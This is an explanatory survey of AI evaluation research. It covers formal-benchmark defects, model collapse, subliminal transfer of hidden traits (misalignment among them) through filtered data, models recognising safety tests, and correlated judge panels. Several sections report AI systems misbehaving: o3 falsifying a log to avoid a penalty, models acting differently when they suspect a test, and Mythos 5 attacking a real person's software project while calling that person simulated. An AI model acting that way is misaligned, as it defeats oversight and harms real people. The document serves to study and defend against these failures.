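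In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found 398 defects that a computer could confirm. Many of the versions overlap, so this count isn't an error rate. Lean's conventions can also change a problem's meaning without anyone noticing. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which can't be negative.

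Defects in formal statements can lower or raise a model's score. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, the formal statements were weaker than the original problems and therefore easier to prove, and scores fell when the researchers used corrected versions. The software around the kernel can fail too. A bug in older versions of Lean let at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass without the usual check.

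A result from 2026 shows why the choice of statement matters. OpenAI proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official version of this Millennium Prize problem lists four alternatives. The proof establishes two of them, both involving an outside force, so it doesn't settle what happens without one. Someone who read only that a computer had verified "the Navier–Stokes proof" could easily miss that limit.

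*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the formal statement from an existing public collection of the same name and made only technical changes. This makes it less likely that anyone shaped the statement to suit the proof. The collection's contributors review each statement and run automated provers on it, since an unexpected proof or disproof often reveals a bad translation. They have fixed 291 faulty statements so far.

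AI reviewers can miss faulty mathematical statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports that, during the building of a Lean library for statistics, three such statements survived several rounds of checking by AI. A person caught them by constructing counterexamples.

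## What do downstream systems respond to that no judge reported?

A downstream system counts as an observer even though it gives no verdict, because it can reveal a discrepancy by behaving differently, as an animal can when it faces a replica. Researchers have found some discrepancies in AI output only by training a new model on that output and comparing its behavior with that of an identical model trained on the reference.

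### Training on generated images

In 2019, researchers mostly rated image generators with two scores, the Inception Score and FID. Both run generated images through an existing image classifier. The Inception Score measures whether the classifier recognises clear and varied objects, and FID compares the classifier's internal responses to generated and real images. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, instead trained a new classifier entirely on generated images and scored the generator by the share of real images that classifier labelled correctly.

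Classifiers trained on images from BigGAN-deep, one of the best generators of the time, were 28% to 42% less accurate than those trained on real images, depending on whether they had one guess or five. Two other types of generator did substantially better. Neither of the older scores predicted these results.

A classifier learns from the whole collection of images, so gaps that no single image reveals can make it less accurate. If a generator drew every teapot from the side, each picture might look fine, but a classifier trained on them would do badly on a teapot seen from above. The new score also revealed that the generators had failed to capture particular classes of object, which nobody had reported before. Low scores show which classes to examine, but not whether the images were unrealistic, wrongly labelled or too alike.

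### Copies of copies

Losses can build up when each model trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) called this model collapse. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, a model may overlook less common text, so its successor learns from only part of the original material. Nearly all the language models the team trained this way tended to repeat phrases.

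Rare material can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain bird, and each model trains on 10,000 sentences sampled from the previous model and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance that mentions of the bird have vanished is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 37%, after one generation and about 73% after five. Once they are gone they can't return, and someone who reads the sentences one at a time won't notice the loss.

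*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objected that these experiments threw away the earlier data at each step. When synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data, collapse no longer occurred. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates an average from n observations with variance σ², then generates n new observations around its estimate. If the next model sees only the newest batch, the errors add up, and after t generations the estimate has variance tσ²/n. If every batch stays in the pool, the newest makes up only 1/t of the data, so the variance is

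(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n. After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times its original value in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second.

However, 100 batches of real observations would have cut the variance to a hundredth. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. The second case is also a collapse by that definition, but not if collapse means that the model gets steadily worse until it is useless.

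This difference explains some of the conflicting claims. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes both a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving and the criticism that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training. Both can be right, because a model that has stopped improving may still be useful.

Researchers now generally think model collapse is avoidable, but they don't consider the problem solved. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) concludes from earlier work that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and how the sample size changes. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every generation. There is less evidence about commercial models, and *Dream machine* (2026), one author's account of AI and the creative economy,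 calls it mixed and notes that most companies haven't disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Anyone could in principle find the gaps that model collapse leaves by comparing whole collections of text. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is much harder to find. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it generate unrelated material. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and used the rest to train a student model, which started as a copy of the same base model. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect occurred with number sequences, code and written reasoning, and it passed on misaligned behaviour as well as favourite animals.

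In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with number sequences. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal and think about it all the time, then asked it to continue lists of numbers between 0 and 999. They collected 30,000 continuations, filtered them and kept 10,000 to train the student, which never saw the instruction. They trained a control student on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction.

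The researchers also tested preferences for actors and politicians. In one case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But after training on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen students named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral, a model from another company, hardly changed.

Cloud's team tried to identify the trait from the data alone. They asked other language models to judge the data and put samples of it into a model's prompt as examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that none of the team's methods worked. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the teacher's sequences from the control sequences. Given one of each, it would correctly tell them apart only 53% of the time.

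The 53% figure is for single sequences, but the student trains on thousands. In the bell-curve model, it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.11. If that small advantage isn't noise, averaging over about 350 sequences from one source would raise accuracy to 84%, and averaging over 10,000 would raise it to nearly 100%. Even then, an inspector would know only that the two sets differed, but not whether the difference had anything to do with pandas.

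In their lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) explain how weak signals add up in training. If the instruction to love owls makes each of 10,000 sequences 1% more probable, it makes the whole set 1.01^10,000, or about 10⁴³, times more probable. Training pushes the student towards whatever would make the whole set more probable, which includes behaving as if it had received the instruction.

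Someone with access to the model's weights can use this reasoning for detection. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for an instruction that would make the original model likely to produce the numbers in the dataset. They first adjusted a block of numerical inputs that stood in for the instruction, then had the same model put that block into words and kept the sentences that best fitted the data. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other search methods, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed the instructions, failed in all 20 of their runs.

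Some datasets that had left the student unchanged also passed on the trait when Hu and colleagues altered how the student trained, for instance by adjusting only the part that converts words into numbers. So a student's lack of change is only weak evidence that its training data are harmless.

### Why the base model matters

A theorem by Cloud's team helps explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. One sufficiently small training step on any teacher output moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise the theorem in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

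In outline, call the shared weights θ and the teacher's weights θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. A step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless their outputs already match, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the overlap could then be positive or negative. The theorem doesn't say how strongly a particular trait will transfer after thousands of steps on filtered text.

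In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the trait was the ability to count letters. A Qwen teacher that did this with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and students were trained on those answers. Students based on the same model improved at counting letters by 17 to 32 percentage points, depending on the training method, while a control student did not improve. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. The answers contained a difference that affected the Qwen students but not the Nemotron student, much as a warm tail affects only a snake that senses infrared.

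Hadley and Gultepe suspect that the numbers reflect accidental connections inside a particular model, not a real association between numbers and owls. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the association were real, the noise should have weakened transfer, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

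Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it generated numbers, the trait barely transferred. The shift for the same animal has different side effects on numbers in a different model, so a student built on that model can't pick it up as easily.

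### How strict is the dependence?

Sharing a base model helps greatly but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students on number sequences. The table shows how many students became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the median increase among those students.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them, percentage points |
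|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

It would be rare for more than 5% of students to exceed every control by chance, so some transfer occurred in every row. But the median increases include only the students that exceeded the controls, so the typical effect between different models was even smaller. The models were also small, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage their general language ability.

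In the Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared, which a statistician could measure. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained.

Transfer between different models was much more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. More kinds of student could learn the difference from these probabilities, but some of the signal was barely hidden, because the teacher also assigned higher probabilities to words related to its favourite animal. Excluding animal names from the training calculation greatly reduced transfer.

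Ordinary prose can also carry traits between models. Hu and colleagues selected examples from a real dataset of human preferences by how well each example agreed with a hidden instruction. Training on these examples made models sycophantic or misaligned, even when the trained model was different from the one used to select the examples.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues also trained all the weights and still found transfer, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

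Nief and colleagues' evidence that the effect depends on context is harder to dismiss. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when it had the same standard system prompt in training and testing. When the test left out that prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% baseline. A developer who tested the student only without the prompt could easily have missed the trait.

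### When the student sees only scores

A model that learns from a judge's scores is downstream of the judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored the lists. The students never saw anything the judge wrote. Kim and Choi compared pairs of students whose judges preferred different animals, and in 17 of 46 valid experiments the students' preferences moved significantly towards their own judge's animal.

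The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and often didn't change the answers students gave. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The judge's score was the probability it assigned to the student's text. That is more detailed than a mark out of ten, so the experiment doesn't show how much would transfer through an ordinary rubric. In further experiments with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies transferred to the students' answers.

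### Late, expensive and hard to trace

Developers can detect a trait in a student model only after it has been trained, whereas a maintainer can reject a patch before it enters a project. They also have to test for the right trait, and few would think to check whether training on numbers had changed a model's favourite politician. Blank and colleagues could predict fairly well which animal preferences would transfer, but only by testing each named animal. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training process will pass on.

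Results vary between runs, so one student and one control are rarely enough. Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds for each trait. Looking for an unknown trait takes even more work. Egan and colleagues had a teacher generate data for seven different tasks, trained a copy of the base model on each dataset and compared the changes in weights. They looked for a change that was consistent across the datasets, because a trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed vary from task to task.

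When the researchers exaggerated that change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. But their calculation always produces some common change, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to exaggerate the change, read the results and decide what it means.

The student's most obvious change may not match the teacher's trait either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits often rise together, so a teacher with one favourite colour can make a student favour similar colours. Hadley and Gultepe point out that someone may correctly trace a behaviour to a dataset and still not know how the two are related.

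A developer could get an earlier warning by training a trial student before the real one. To be a good guide, the trial student would need the same base model as the real one and much the same training. The Nemotron student, for example, gave no sign that the letter-counting teacher's answers were unusual.

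## What happens when the tested model is the one judging whether the scene is real?

Evaluators also test how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat, deceive someone or cause harm. They can't safely do this in a real company, so they invent one, with made-up colleagues, files and software responses. The invented scene is now the replica, real use is the reference, and the tested model is the receiver. A scene can look realistic to the people who wrote it and still contain a cue that lets the model recognize it as invented, such as a file name that appears mainly in benchmarks.

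Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the test and then misbehave in real use. A test can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that treats a scene as fictional may do things it would avoid if it treated the people in it as real.

### Telling tests from real use

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognize a test in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They gathered 1,000 transcripts of models at work from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) give the best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. These scores are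 areas under the ROC curve, or side-by-side accuracy, so guessing would score 0.5. Agentic transcripts may be easier to judge because each simulated tool reply is another chance for the scene to look fake.

In their own benchmark, Li and colleagues gave 746 transcripts to 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the bell-curve model, these scores correspond to classifying 69% to 81% of single transcripts correctly. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest in its family. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose from almost nothing to near the US level in a few months.

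Some of this success may have little to do with realism. Chats made up 76% of the tests in the benchmark but only 56% of the real transcripts. A model that labeled every chat a test and every agentic session real would score 0.60 without detecting anything staged. How test-like a session looked also depended on which model had produced it, and every judge found real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

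The wording of the question also affected GPT-5.4's answers. It classed at most 5% of tasks from two benchmarks as tests when the researchers asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model can recognise a test when asked but never mention it while working. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took three measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A fresh copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. One monitor searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during the task for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work.

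| Source of transcripts | Called a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test unprompted | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise almost every test, largely from obvious cues such as exam-style questions. But it mentioned an alignment test in only about 27% of its runs on the scheming tests. In the other runs, it may have recognised the test without mentioning it, or it may have recognised the test only when asked. The true rate of awareness during those tests could therefore be anywhere from 27% to almost 100%.

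A model that mentions tests less often may still recognise them at least as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenes where they could sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus mentioned the possibility of a test in 17% of runs with reasoning, and Sonnet in 36%. When the researchers asked the models directly, though, Opus was slightly better at telling these scenes from real use.

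Training can change how often a model mentions tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which its o3 model mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during training that contained none. In one test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that training and o3's release, its misbehaviour in this test fell from 95% of runs to under 1%, and metagaming from 55% to 3%. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may only have learned to stop writing about oversight.

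Developers can also look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the report it published with the model, found that the model had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a later card, in which 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts scored high for internal awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

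A high score there means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The score combines noticing a test with responding to it, which an animal experiment would try to separate. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether the effect improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

### Scoring the scene

Many of these tests use Petri, a tool in which one AI model simulates a scenario for another by playing the user and making up the software's responses. To find out whether models recognised the task itself or the way it was staged, Souly and colleagues built a version of Petri that imitated Claude Code, a coding assistant, and used it to recreate ordinary tasks from AISI's own work.

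Models that compared the restaged sessions with the real ones performed close to chance, and the most accurate was right 62% of the time. When the task offered an opportunity for sabotage, all of them again found the staged session more test-like than real use. They seem to have recognized those tests from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do many such high-stakes jobs in real use. They add that a model given the same suspicious job in real use would be suspicious too, so the test could still be a reasonable guide.

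The comparison wasn't completely fair, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge compared them with its own staged sessions. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model's style can affect how real a session looks.

Researchers can also use the tested model's judgment to improve a scene. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri draft several versions of each step. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the most realistic one. To score the finished scene, the researchers showed the tested model a staged transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the staged one half the time.

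Sonnet 4.6 picked the staged transcript as the real one 10% of the time before the revisions and 26% after. The share rose from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. All three could still usually tell the two transcripts apart. In a related experiment, the less capable Haiku 4.5 picked the staged transcript 66% of the time before revisions and 83% after. Haiku must have been responding to some difference between the transcripts, as a chick does when it prefers a painted rod to a beak.

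The real transcripts for this score were 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, so a model might have picked them out by their age or subject. For a closer match, Ahlqvist and colleagues restaged 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still preferred the staged version less than 20% of the time when the team used either of its methods alone.

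Making a scene more realistic can also change what it tests. The revised scenes were longer and introduced harmful requests more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in them, while GPT-5.5 behaved better. GPT-5.5 improved partly because the scenes no longer gave it much reason to take drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator unasked. Lower suspicion alone therefore can't explain the difference in behaviour.

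Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead started from real conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of its own simulated conversations as tests, about the same rate as for real ones. For coding sessions, the researchers also had to simulate the replies from tools. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code and past replies, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated version as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without access to them.

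That is almost exactly what guessing would produce, but as with the zebrafish, an even average could hide consistent differences. The judge was also a different model from the one under test, GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 might respond to other cues.

### A real person mistaken for part of the test

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing models' hacking skills on a simulated network with access to the real internet. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real stranger's software project while describing that person as simulated. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

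In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI without an internet connection. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the stranger was real and had nothing to do with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

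After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 edits. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm.

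A model's answer to a direct question is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. The question may also prompt a check that the model doesn't make while working, since many of the attacking runs contained no reasoning about real harm.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the stranger as simulated. For example, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project's owner was an AI, although people use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found was a reason to continue the task, and they suspect a form of motivated reasoning.

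The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Better training or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed.

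A model can also behave well because it lacks the opportunity to misbehave. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage either, but its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles.

Suspecting a simulation is also different from suspecting a test of one's conduct. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it still attempted the final stage in 32%. A model may see less reason to hold back if it thinks its surroundings are fake, but may hold back more if it expects someone to grade its conduct. A single "awareness" score that combines the two suspicions could hide both effects.

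### Changing what the model recognises

Researchers can separate better training from better recognition by changing what a model has reason to think about the scene and keeping everything else the same, most simply by telling it that the scene is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success on safety tests, but telling them the test's correct objective or an incorrect one shifted their success substantially in opposite directions.

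An agent that already treats the scene as a test learns nothing from being told so, so the lack of change after the general announcement doesn't show that recognising a test is harmless. All six models in the study did worse on the safety tests than in comparable real use, which means tests don't always make a model look safer than it is.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment with a more specific announcement, one added sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted.

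Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can weaken its recognition of a test instead, much as the clear spheres blocked the echo from a robotic frog's throat. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment from an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one internal pattern associated with being tested led a Claude model to mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. If the same procedure made the newer models attack in AISI's scenarios, their good behaviour there would seem to depend on recognising the test. If it made no difference, better training would be the more likely explanation, unless the models recognised the test in some way the procedure didn't block.

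Each of these measures still has to be checked against behaviour in real use, as *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues. Williams and colleagues did this by forecasting how often a model would misbehave, then counting how often it did after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, although the worst was too low by a factor of 21. The method works best for common problems, because a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million.

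## What can evaluators take from the animal experiments, and where does the comparison fail?

Nobody has tested ethologists' methods as a complete procedure for AI evaluation. The procedure below is inferred from the animal results, and experiments on AI judges support some parts of it better than others.

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' records for their family doctors and must decide whether the summaries are good enough.

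### Start with the person who will use the output

Ground squirrels warm their tails for rattlesnakes but not for gopher snakes, so anyone studying the signal has to know which snake it is for. The hospital should likewise start with the observer who will use the summaries, a family doctor who reads each one in about two minutes and doesn't have the hospital's record.

However, the doctor can't be the only judge, which is one way AI evaluation differs from the animal experiments. A robot that every cockroach treats as a cockroach has succeeded, because the researchers wanted to know how cockroaches respond. A doctor's approval matters only as evidence that the summary is clear and safe to act on. The doctor can judge whether it is clear but doesn't have the patient's record, so only another judge who has it could notice that the summary leaves out a reaction the patient had to an antibiotic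 on the ward.

### Find out how much good work varies

Live fish also differ from one another, so Papaspyros and colleagues compared random halves of their live-pair recordings before drawing conclusions about the robot. The hospital could likewise have several doctors summarise the same records and mix their summaries, unlabelled, with the model's. If judges reject 30% of the doctors' summaries, rejecting 35% of the model's is only slight evidence against the model. A 30% rejection rate for human work is realistic, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they reviewed.

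Matching the baseline isn't always enough. The best a robotic fish can do is behave like a live one, but a model can write a better summary than a doctor. If doctors leave a drug reaction out of one summary in ten, a model that does the same is no worse than current practice but still dangerous.

### Plant faults one at a time

The cockroach experiments isolated the effect of scent by changing nothing else about the robot. The hospital can isolate the effect of a single fault by adding it to an accurate summary without changing the length or layout. The table shows which faults each judge should be able to notice, as predicted from the information the judge receives rather than measured.

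| Discrepancy | Family doctor with the summary | Model judge with the summary | Model judge with summary and record | Program that compares doses with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose changed from 5 mg to 10 mg, both normal | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dose changed from 5 mg to 500 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reaction to an antibiotic left out | No | No | Yes | No |
| Urgent follow-up test buried in the last line | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
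| Record lists a drug the patient has stopped taking | Perhaps, from knowing the patient | No | No | No |

A judge that could notice a fault may still miss it, so the hospital has to count how many faults the judge catches. It also has to test harmless changes, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every fault. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests model judges with edits that should reverse the verdict and with edits to layout or wording that shouldn't affect it. The hospital needs a fair number of trials even if the judge catches every fault. A judge that misses 5% of faults has about a 5% chance of catching 60 out of 60.

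Faults that someone inserts by hand may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes. For example, a changed dose stands out if another line still gives the old one. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this by planting false values in the source passages and letting AI systems write answers from them, so any false value a system adopts appears in the system's own words. Three model judges then receive the answers with the original passages, but are not told what was changed.

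The mix of items matters too. In one experiment in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, most of the new prints were variations on wasps, and the birds became less selective over about ten days. They had become more selective with an easier mix. The researchers suspect that the birds had less motivation to try because the prints were so hard to tell apart. A human rater who meets one subtle fault after another may react the same way, so the planted faults should vary in difficulty and appear among sound summaries.

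### Give the judge the record

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much seeing the source helps model judges. In one example, a user asked about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, and a system answered that its sources didn't settle the question. A judge given only this answer found no fault in three separate runs. When also given the sources, it flagged that one of them included a price range.

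On a larger set of claims, three judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The measure weights sound and faulty items equally, so these scores correspond to a distinguishing advantage of at most 0.17 without the source and at least 0.55 with it. The more expensive judges cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the best judge without the source scored much lower than the worst judge with it.

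When a judge saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to an output's claims, it still found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. The hospital shouldn't rely on this shortcut, though. If a summary never mentions the antibiotic reaction, a note about the reaction isn't relevant to any of the summary's claims, so the judge might never receive the note.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 were correct about the direction of the result, but only 32 met the numerical standard they had set. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the benefit of showing a judge the source than for their general theory of judging.

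### Allow questions and report the conditions

A virtual fish that matched hours of recordings could no longer keep pace with a live partner once the two could respond to each other. If family doctors will be able to question the model in real use, they should also question it in the test. A doctor might ask why a dose went up, and the model might invent a reason, a fault that doctors could not find by reading any number of finished summaries.

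The choice of measure can also hide a difference. In another of the printed-insect experiments, newly hatched chicks took a median of 1.28 seconds to attack a wasp print and 0.86 seconds to attack a fly print. Their acceptance rate alone would not have shown this difference, because they attacked every print they were offered. A doctor who spends an extra minute on a summary before approving it may likewise have noticed a difference.

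The claim that doctors accept the summaries is as vague as the claim that AIBO fooled dogs. A more useful report might state that a model judge with the full record and no time limit flagged 54 of 60 changed doses, 12 of 60 omitted reactions and 6 of 60 harmless rewordings (these figures are invented). The judge's advantage, which is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for doses but only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for omissions. Averaging over both kinds of fault would hide how little the judge helps with omissions.

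### When judges share a blind spot

If one judge misses many omissions, the hospital might add two more. Suppose each of the three misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose 15% of faults lie in a blind spot that all three share. Each judge still misses 20% overall if it misses 5.9% of the remaining faults, and the share that all three miss becomes

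0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 0.15.

| Faults missed by | Independent judges | Judges with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 20% | 20% |
| At least two of the three | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 15.0% |

Testing the judges separately can't distinguish these cases, because each judge's error rate is the same in all of them. The out-of-date record is a blind spot of this kind, since a model judge, a dose-checking program and a hospital doctor would all compare the summary with that record and approve it.

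Rejecting a summary whenever any judge objects also produces more false alarms. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of sound summaries, three independent judges will together reject about 27% of them.

Researchers measure this overlap with the correlation between judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes are no guide to another's, and 1 if both err on exactly the same items. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

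n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. In the example above, ρ is 0.71, so the three judges are worth about 1.2. This number describes how much the judges' average error rate varies by chance. It doesn't predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

Real panels of models are worth far fewer independent judges than they contain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used similar questions and found that 32 models were worth about two independent judges.

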